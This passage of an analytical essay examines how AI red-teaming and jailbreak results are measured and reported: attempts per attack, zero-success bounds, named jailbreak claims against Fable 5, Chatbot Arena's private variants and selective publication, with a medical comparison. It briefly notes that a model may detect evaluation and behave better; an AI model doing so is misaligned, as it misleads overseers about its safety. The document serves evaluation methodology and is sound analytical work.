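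The missing number of tries matters more. If OpenAI sent each request once, 8.5% of the attacks worked. An attacker with 15 independent tries at each request would then succeed on 8.5% of requests if the same few fail every time, and on about 74% if all are equally weak (1 − 0.915¹⁵ ≈ 0.74). Readers can't tell from the announcement where in that range Astra falls. (This 8.5% has no connection with Astra's 8.5% on the Gray Swan test, which already allows for 15 tries.)

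OpenAI did test repeated attacks for the system card. It gave attackers that adapt to the model's answers a budget of n attempts, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is much closer to what a customer worried about persistent attackers needs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day as the card, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol but gives no rate.

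A paper can also describe the rise in the refusal rate from 59% to 91.5% as either an increase of about half in refusals or a drop of about four fifths in successful attacks.

### Choosing before and after the results

Each of these measures can be preferable for good reasons. A company whose agents read thousands of web pages, each with at most one attack on it, wants the rate per attempt. A bank that expects one determined attacker wants to know how often someone succeeds within 15 or 200 tries. If a tester picks the measure that fits the question before running the test, the result is informative even if another measure would have looked worse.

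Choosing the measure after seeing the results, rather than before, makes it easier to report an improvement that is only luck. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, so that each measure has an even chance of favouring it. With five unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). Measures taken from the same log overlap, which lowers the chance, but it stays above one half, so a developer that publishes the best of the five will usually report an improvement even though the model is no safer.

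Outsiders rarely know when a developer chose a measure, but they can check whether it kept the same one across releases and how it handled any switch. Anthropic handled one switch fairly well. In the Sonnet 5 card, it reported results on both its old prompt-injection benchmark and the Gray Swan test that would replace it, and explained that its models had nearly reached the maximum score on the old one. Readers knew which test was coming before they saw Opus 5's score. The switch cut the maximum number of attempts on the main external benchmark from 100 to 15, which lowers the reported attack success rates. But Anthropic still publishes results for 200 attempts per scenario elsewhere in the Opus 5 card, so it isn't hiding what persistent attackers can achieve.

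A test's rules can also affect the rate in ways that are easy to miss. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a contest in which 0.19% of attacks succeeded. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario on each model. Participants who had broken a scenario had little reason to keep attacking it, so they probably made more attempts on the scenarios they hadn't yet broken. That would make the overall rate lower than if attempts had been spread evenly across scenarios. The same rule applied to every model in the contest, so it distorts comparisons between them less.

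### The least a rate must carry

Besides the denominator, the number of tries and the judge's error rate, a reader needs to know whether the tester counted attempts or goals, where the attacks came from, who or what judged them, and exactly how the model was configured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released under two names with different safeguards, so a correct model name may not be enough without the safeguard settings. These facts fit into two sentences, though a full report needs more.

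Anthropic's coding result for Opus 5 comes close to complete reporting. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the model followed injected instructions in 0.56% of 8,000 attempts (200 in each of 40 scenarios) and at least once in 13 of the scenarios. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models. The result lacks only the judge's error rate, which could make a large difference when the measured success rate is as low as 0.56%.

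## What a test with no successful attacks shows

No attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. A model that never fails would produce this result, but a model that fails occasionally would also produce it quite often. How often depends mainly on the size of the test.

### The highest failure rate that fits a clean result

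If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still fits a clean result, statisticians usually take the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. For the 129 browser scenarios, each attempted ten times, the bound is 2.3% of scenarios.

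If the true attack success rate were above 0.57%, a test of 520 prompts would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test. The 0.57% bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and only to failures the judge catches. If the judge catches 90% of harmful responses, the bound rises to about 0.64%. The bound also assumes that the developer didn't run several tests and publish only the one with the fewest successful attacks.

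The same formula gives the chance that a flawed model passes. A model that fails on 0.1% of harmful requests would give about a thousand harmful answers per million such requests, but it would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594). A tester would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. For a model that fails 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough.

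If none of 520 test prompts gets a harmful answer, a developer can say that fewer than about one in 174 requests of this kind would get one. That may be all a customer needs to know about insults, but for weapon instructions even one failure in 10,000 may be too many, and a model with that failure rate would pass the test 95% of the time.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model has some elevated harm rate with the hypothesis that it has half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. Multiplying the odds we gave the higher rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds we should give it afterwards.

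A test of 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance of producing no successful attacks if the true success rate is 0.1%, and a 77.1% chance if it is 0.05%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44% after seeing no successes. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%.

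Kaur's formulas also cover a test in which exactly one attempt succeeds. The table shows the probability that someone who started at 50% should hold after each result.

| Harm rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after 0 successes in 520 | Chance of the higher rate after 1 success in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
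| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

When one hypothesis has half the rate of the other, a test of n prompts with no successes changes the odds between them as much as a test with a single success if the higher rate is about 0.69/n. Above that point the clean result changes the odds more, and below it the single success does. The crossing point is about 0.133% for 520 prompts and about 0.0007% for 100,000 independent prompts, so a larger test makes a clean result worth citing for rarer harms.

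Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks, since a clean result can outweigh "a single reproduced failure". This is true but less surprising than it sounds, as the first two rows of the table show. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 attempts, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it also favours the lower one. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.133% and 0.267%. Kaur notes in the body of the paper that a single failure can favour either rate, but a reader of the abstract could easily miss this.

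These comparisons are also only about rates. A clean result barely bears on whether a model can produce a certain harm at all.

Very rare harms require impractically large tests. If the higher rate is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds that the model has that rate. For such harms, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, would need 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

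Kaur works at APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in more demanding tests. But anyone can check the formulas, and the treatment of zero events goes back to a 1983 medical paper. The analysis is weaker on harm rates, which Kaur had to assume because developers have published few estimates. Whether 520 prompts are enough depends on the harm rate, which is unknown before the test and often remains unknown afterwards.

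It is also uncertain how well the prompts represent real use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### Checking that the testers could have succeeded

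Testers who cannot break any model will also report a clean result. Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with the chance that the whole test procedure succeeds against an unsafe model (q₁) and against an acceptable one (q₀). After n independent clean runs, the likelihood ratio is ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ.

If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean run has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, which lowers a 50% suspicion that the model is unsafe to 10%. With fixed prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts. A clean run by a weak team that breaks 2% of unsafe models and 1% of acceptable ones would leave the suspicion almost unchanged. So would one by a team that breaks nearly all models, at the same rate whether they are unsafe or acceptable. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean run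 lowers the suspicion only to 40%.

A tester can estimate q₁ with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that labs routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them. The control can still overstate how well the test works on the new model if that model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves better than usual. Estimating q₀ is harder because the tester needs a model known to be acceptable.

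Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes something close to a positive control. Anthropic's automated attacker got Claude Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of cyberattack tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. The Opus results show that the attacker could succeed. However, Anthropic built it while improving its safeguards and trained those safeguards on attacks from automated attackers, so Fable 5 may have had an advantage against this one.

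Two outside tests in the same card show why the tester's skill matters. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message cyber requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testing the same launch version of the safeguards, developed its own jailbreak within a few hours and got answers to such requests. The partner's result is good evidence that Fable 5 blocked well-known attacks, but it did not show that nobody could get the answers.

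### When a hundred attempts are one trial

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts within a campaign are not. If the tester's line of thought leads away from the model's weakness, a hundred attempts can all fail for the same reason. According to Kaur, a second independent trial requires someone to start again without knowing what the earlier tester learned.

The bound depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. A hundred independent failures would rule out a success rate above 3% per attempt. One failed campaign of a hundred attempts rules out only a campaign success rate above 95%. Five failed campaigns lower that bound to 45%, and it takes 59 to lower it to 5%. A single campaign by a team with a good record can still be more informative than thousands of fixed prompts, but this depends on the team's record, not on how many messages it sent.

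Testers can't avoid the problem by using only fixed prompts, either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts at 7,826 harmful goals. The two models stopped nearly all the attacks that used fixed disguises, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. A tester who had tried only the fixed disguises would have reported that almost every attack failed.

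Results on fixed prompts can also depend on one another, because benchmarks often include many variants of one request. A rough correction for this clustering is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 to 1. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with ρ at 0.1, they would count as about 274 independent prompts, and the bound after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If every family passed or failed as a whole, there would be 52 independent trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

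An example from Kaur shows how clustering can make a published result ambiguous. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were harmful. The number could have been anywhere from four to 20, which puts the rate per response between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per response, because responses are what they receive.

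If all 1,640 responses had been harmless, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.18% on the rate of harmful responses, while counting only the 328 prompts would give 0.91%. The right bound for responses lies between the two, and calculating it requires knowing how often the five responses to a prompt agree. Anthropic mentioned that one of the four prompts had disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which gives some indication of this but not enough to calculate the bound.

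### Fable 5 and the missing universal jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky cybersecurity requests. The Decoder reported that, according to Anthropic, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most readers would assume the testers spent those hours attacking Fable 5.

In the system card, Anthropic attributes roughly 1,000 hours to a public contest in which participants attacked the older Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The classifier was the same, but the component that screens a model's internal activity had to be trained separately for Opus. Anthropic estimated the hours from the about 100,000 attempts it had counted by 5 June. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

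Anthropic discloses the substitution and lists other limits of the contests. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. Anthropic did well to choose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would show the safeguards working rather than a lack of ability.

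The finding of no successful attacks also applies only to universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines in the card as those that unblock most or all cyber tasks at once. Participants in the public contest found two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task. It makes sense to count the two kinds separately, because a universal jailbreak lets an attacker do harm at a much larger scale, but "no universal jailbreak" is a much narrower claim than "no jailbreak".

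Specialists got further than the contestants. After its first success, AISI spent about two more days on longer tasks and found jailbreaks that sometimes got the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The company also spent about five days trying a known technique but found no universal jailbreak. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

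Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that government, private and internal teams had red-teamed Fable's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total" and that none had yet found a universal jailbreak. It didn't break the total down by team or by model. It added that someone would probably find one eventually, so it was not claiming that none existed.

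Two public claims seemed to contradict the statement. Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another model, that the rest contained only general public information, and that the method hadn't defeated the classifiers. The other claim came from Amazon researchers and prompted the government's order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive who said that Anthropic was not paying her. She called it "the model working as intended"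 in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

Neither claim amounts to a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards, so both are consistent with the narrow statement. On 30 June, when the government lifted its restrictions, Anthropic wrote that it still knew of no such jailbreak. Anthropic also wrote in the June statement that nobody had disclosed to it a "concerning non-universal potential jailbreak that led to a harmful result". This is harder to defend, because three days earlier it had published the results from AISI and Trajectory Labs. The sentence is consistent with those results only if "harmful result" means harm in the real world, or if Anthropic didn't consider those jailbreaks concerning.

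Anthropic was also the judge in these disputes. In a draft severity scale published after it restored access, Anthropic rates a jailbreak as informational if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. This is a sensible way to rank risks, but it means that the same behaviour can count as a serious jailbreak one year and as informational the next if other companies' models have caught up.

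### Hours as a denominator

The rule of three can use hours of work instead of attempts if every hour has the same chance of success. If testers have no success in 1,000 hours, the success rate is at most about three per 1,000 hours, and an attacker who worked for 40 hours would have at most an 11% chance of succeeding.

Attackers learn as they go, so what a test with no successful attacks shows depends on how the hours were divided. If 1,000 people each tried for an hour and failed, that would rule out a success rate above 0.3% for one-hour efforts, but it would be very weak evidence about what a team could do in five weeks. Failure by five teams that each spent 200 hours would be direct evidence about five-week efforts, but would rule out only a success rate above 45%. Anthropic doesn't say which of these the public contest resembled, but its figures work out at one attempt every 36 seconds,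 which suggests many quick tries.

Testers' access also matters. Anthropic concluded from its earlier work with government testers that showing them the classifiers' scores helped them find weaknesses faster, and that sustained work uncovered more complex ones. An hour of that kind of testing is more informative than an hour in a contest without automation or rewinding. AISI warned in its findings for the card that the time it spent on Fable 5 does not measure how the model's safeguards compare with those of other models.

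Hours are the right unit for a claim about how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic made such a claim when it wrote that it expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. The 1,000 contest hours hardly test this claim, but the work by AISI and Trajectory Labs does. Even if we treat both as independent campaigns that failed to find a universal jailbreak, two failures rule out only a success rate above 78%. To make the thousands of hours informative, Anthropic would need to publish how many teams worked separately, how long each team spent, what access it had, and how quickly that team could break a model with weaker safeguards.

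## How selective reporting shifts the beliefs of labs, customers and regulators

Readers who don't know how many tests a developer ran will usually change their beliefs by the wrong amount when they read the one it publishes. In a simple case, we can calculate the size of the error.

### One clean run, or the best of five

Suppose a safe model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of a certain kind of request, and an unsafe model to 1%. A customer thinks a developer's model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer then tests the model on 100 independent prompts and reports that none produced a harmful answer.

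A safe model gets through such a test 90.5% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), and an unsafe one 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). By Bayes' rule, the customer should now believe:

P(unsafe) = 0.366 / (0.366 + 0.905) ≈ 29%

But suppose the developer ran five separate tests, each with 100 new prompts, and published one that came out clean. It can do this whenever at least one of the five is clean. That is almost certain for a safe model, and for an unsafe one the chance is 1 − 0.634⁵, or about 89.8%. The customer should then believe:

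P(unsafe) = 0.898 / (0.898 + 1.000) ≈ 47%

The published report is the same whether the developer ran one test or ran five and reported only a clean one. A customer who doesn't know about the other four tests will put the chance that the model is unsafe at 29%, when the evidence supports 47%, barely below the 50% the customer started from. The effect on decisions is larger. A customer who buys whenever a developer reports a clean run would accept 37% of unsafe models if developers ran one test each, and 90% if they ran five.

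The other four results would have told the customer a great deal:

| Clean runs out of five | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

The 47% is an average over all these cases. A customer who knows that the developer picked one run out of five, but doesn't know the results of the other four, can't make a better estimate than 47%.

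### Why silence should give a seller away

Economists have an argument that selective reporting shouldn't fool anyone. If ten developers' models fail on 1%, 2%, and so on up to 10% of a test, and none of the developers publishes its result, customers will assume the average, 5.5%. The five developers with lower rates then gain by publishing. Once they do, the average among the rest is 8%, so the developers at 6% and 7% publish too. This continues until every developer has published except the worst, which gains nothing by publishing, and customers correctly take silence to mean the worst result.

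Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman and a buyer, and suggests that it also fits a regulated firm and its regulator. The salesman has a number of facts about the product and may conceal any of them, but can't lie. The proof is short. The salesman could always disclose everything, so the report he chooses never leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases unless they are too low in others. They are never too low, so they must be right every time. (Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.)

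Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that no unreported fact is better than the worst reported one. So selected results need not mislead anyone who knows how many there were to choose from. In the example above, a customer who knows there were five runs estimates 47%, which is correct on average, but still lacks the information in the table.

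### What fails when nobody knows how many tests exist

The argument assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom admits that this is extreme, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He leaves to others the alternative case, in which nobody can check how many facts the salesman has.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about things they could safely reveal. In a later paper, Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, restates the relevant model. Sometimes the seller has no information, and can't prove it. Buyers who hear nothing don't know whether the seller is hiding bad news or has no news, so sellers with bad news can hide among those with none. If p is the chance that a seller has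 a result and G is the chance that a result is bad enough to hide, the chance that a silent seller has nothing to hide is:

(1 − p) / (1 − p + pG)

Suppose half of all developers run the 100-prompt test once and publish the result if it is clean, while the other half run no test. G is then about 36%, and there is a 73% chance that a silent developer ran no test. Customers should put the chance that a silent developer's model is unsafe at about 60%, compared with 87% if they knew that every developer had run the test. Developers that failed the test therefore look safer because others never ran it.

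Red-teaming has a worse form of the same problem, because readers of a published test don't know how many others were run. If half of developers run one test and half run five and publish a clean one, customers who see a clean report should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 40%. That is too high for a developer that ran one test (29%) and too low for one that ran five (47%). A developer that ran only one test has no way to prove it.

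Making sellers pay damages when they are caught withholding information may not help much. In Dye's 2015 model, sellers disclose less often as the damages rise, over a wide range of conditions. This is because the damages go to the buyers, who are therefore willing to pay more when a seller discloses nothing.

Some theorists are more optimistic. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* studies a biased researcher whose effort readers can't observe. The researcher has to do extra research to be believed, and in equilibrium discloses all of it. This extra research can benefit society, so requiring disclosure could do harm, though the paper also identifies cases in which the researcher withholds evidence. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, find that someone who tests in secret and hides unfavourable results can still persuade a sceptic by showing enough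 favourable ones, if each is precise enough. When the sceptic can take in only a limited number of results, persuasion becomes impossible if the tester has too much at stake.

Neither result is very reassuring for AI. A sceptical customer could demand five clean runs, but a developer would need only about 14 tries on average to collect them from an unsafe model, compared with five or six from a safe one. Automated tests cost so little that this difference would hardly matter. Most customers read a headline figure from a company with a great deal of money at stake in the release. This is close to the case in which Felgenhauer and Schulte find that a rational sceptic would not be persuaded at all.

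### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Even where the economists' assumptions hold, readers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who had to act on whatever was disclosed. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They also predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and withheld more when they expected receivers not to infer bad news from silence. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

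This was an easy case, since every sender had something to disclose. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment closer to red-teaming, in which a researcher could use private information to choose a favourable sample and an evaluator decided whether to approve. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from its predictions.

Both experiments measured how people behave in games, so applying their results to people who buy or regulate AI is an inference. A company that buys an AI agent will probably never get feedback about what the developer left out, so it has little chance to become more sceptical through experience.

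### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The closest evidence from AI comes from a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The operator, called LMArena in 2025 and now Arena, uses the votes to score each model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Arena and published the score of only the one they chose to release. In head-to-head comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 with Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images included. They found no private variants from academic labs.

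These counts were measured, but Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so how much Meta gained is unknown. To estimate the possible gain, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent results from its simulation. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the larger figure and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes two effects of testing many variants.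 A company may find a variant that really is better, which is what a benchmark is for, or one that scored well by luck.

That distinction is right, and it matters for red-teaming too. But LMArena's answer on the identical copies is weaker. It attributes the difference between them to noise because their margins of error overlap, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the best of many scores. If the margins on those copies (about ±21 points) are ordinary 95% intervals, luck alone would lift the best of 27 equally good variants by roughly 20 points. LMArena's estimate is lower because 3,000 votes make each score more precise.

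The two sides also disagree about fairness. Many of the paper's researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena says any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. It also says its policy had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that all companies may test several variants, which suggests the existing version did not.

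The AI researcher Simon Willison thought the operator had missed the main point, which was that letting companies quietly withdraw dozens of variants rewards gaming the leaderboard and hides scores that would show the public how reliably each company builds good models.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. The score of a model tested before release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. This deals with luck, because new votes don't favour the variant that happened to do well earlier. Another change addresses the Llama 4 case. In April 2025, Arena's operator said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. Arena's policy (Arena, 2026) now requires a company that wants a score ready for its launch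 to confirm in writing that the model tested is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Companies may still test several variants, and Arena sends them the results privately before taking the variants down. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time.

New votes on Arena can partly correct a lucky score, but nothing similar corrects a lucky red-team result in a system card. Outsiders also can't count a lab's unpublished safety tests by collecting data from a website, so nobody knows whether testing 27 variants would be unusual in red-teaming.

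### Inside the lab

The people who decide whether to release a model, delay it or add safeguards presumably see a summary of the tests and not the full logs. They will tend to release too early if someone below them has reported the results selectively.

Meta may have reported Llama 4's results selectively, though these were capability results rather than red-teaming results. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. That reaction suggests that the selective reporting misled Zuckerberg as well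 as the public, but LeCun's account is the only evidence cited here.

A lab can also mislead itself unintentionally. Suppose engineers build five versions of a safeguard, all of which let through 1% of harmful requests. They test each on 100 new prompts, choose the version with the fewest failures and report that result to management. The chosen version's measured failure rate will average about 0.1%. Choosing that version was sensible, but the score used to choose it is a bad estimate of how well it works. Testing it again on new prompts would remove the error, for the same reason that fresh votes do on Arena.

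News from outside a lab can also distort its priorities. When a jailbreak spreads on social media, the lab has to respond immediately, even if its own unpublished tests have found something worse. How often this happens is unknown.

### Customers

Customers use announcements, system cards and news stories to choose a product and to decide how much an AI agent may do without supervision. Selective reporting can therefore lead them to buy the wrong model or give an agent too much access.

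They seldom get the figures they would need. Kaur made a preliminary review of nine documents published by leading developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three companies had published about prompt injection. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave attack success rates by type of product, for 1 to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google described Gemini 3's improvement over earlier models without giving absolute rates. (OpenAI has since published results for repeated attempts on Astra.)

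A customer who compared these documents would have found an alarming number, 78.6%, only in Anthropic's. In Milgrom's model, the customer would assume that the other companies had something worse to hide. The laboratory experiments suggest that many customers would instead think less of the company that disclosed the most. That would have been a mistake at least in a comparison with GPT-5.2, because the testing firm Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of that model succeeded 78.5% of the time over several turns of conversation, up from a baseline of 4.3%. The two tests are too different to show which model was safer, but OpenAI's lack of an alarming figure was no reason to prefer its model.

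VentureBeat advises buyers to ask every vendor for such rates and to count a missing answer as a risk, roughly as Milgrom's sceptical buyer does. This advice works best for tests that every serious developer can be expected to have run, because a vendor then can't believably claim to have no data.

### Regulators

A regulator may receive more information than the public does, but unless it knows which tests took place, it has the same problem as a customer. The stakes are higher because it has to decide whether to allow a release, restrict a product or investigate further.

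Kaur's regulator, who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should allow a release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. One clean run of 100 prompts isn't nearly enough, whether or not the developer selected it. Starting from even odds between the safe and unsafe models above, the regulator would need six clean runs, which would lower the chance that the model is unsafe to 0.4%.

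Demanding more evidence doesn't protect the regulator from selection, though. A developer that ran 20 tests on an unsafe model would have at least six clean results to show about 80% of the time. If the regulator knew that 20 tests had been run but saw only six clean results, it should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44%. A regulator that takes the six results at face value underestimates that chance by a factor of about 100, a much larger error than that of the customer misled by a single run.

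Regulators and legislators also hear about successful attacks, which can lead them to the opposite error. Senators are planning hearings after GAO's four successful attacks, and the US government restricted Fable 5 after one report from Amazon researchers. A regulator that responds to whichever attack gets reported may restrict the most studied models. It may also stop taking such reports seriously after several turn out to be minor.

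### Why the two biases don't cancel out

Outsiders mostly publish successful attacks and developers mostly publish low attack success rates, but these biases don't necessarily cancel out for someone who reads both.

If outsiders have made 10,000 independent attempts of the same kind on the model and posted one that worked, the customer with the best-of-five report should keep their estimate at 47%. Even a safe model, which fails 0.1% of the time, would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 attempts, so the post is nearly as likely to appear for a safe model as for an unsafe one.

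A customer who takes both reports at face value will treat the posted success as if it had been a single random attempt. Such a success would be ten times as likely from an unsafe model. Combined with the clean run, it raises the chance that the model is unsafe to 80%:

0.405 × 10 ≈ 4.05, and 4.05 / (1 + 4.05) ≈ 80%

The customer will reach this 80% for almost every model, safe or unsafe, because nearly every model will have had both a clean run and a successful attack. With different numbers, the error could go the other way. The two biases need not be the same size, and the customer can't learn from either report how many attacks failed or how many of the developer's runs were not clean.

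The biases also vary between models. Thousands of people attack a famous chatbot on the day it comes out, while an obscure one may have no published jailbreaks only because hardly anyone has tried. Many readers also see only one kind of evidence. A purchasing manager may read only the system card, while a legislator may read only about the jailbreak.

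## What medicine learned about unpublished trials and switched outcomes

Outsiders can't count the red-team tests that AI developers leave unpublished. Medical researchers once couldn't count unpublished clinical trials either, until they compared trial records held by regulators and ethics committees with published journal articles.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. It must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. This plan, called the protocol, names a primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded. The company later submits the results of the planned analysis with the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check them.

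In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with journal articles on the same trials. If they found no article on a trial, they asked the manufacturer. The FDA had judged some trials questionable, mostly because the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several others.

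| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 published trials looked positive (94%), while the FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials positive (51%). Unpublished trials explain only about half of this gap. If the journals had reported each published trial as the FDA judged it, 37 of the 51 would have looked positive (73%). The rest of the gap comes from 11 trials that the journals presented as positive although the FDA had not judged them so. Nine of those articles left out the result for the planned primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a better result.

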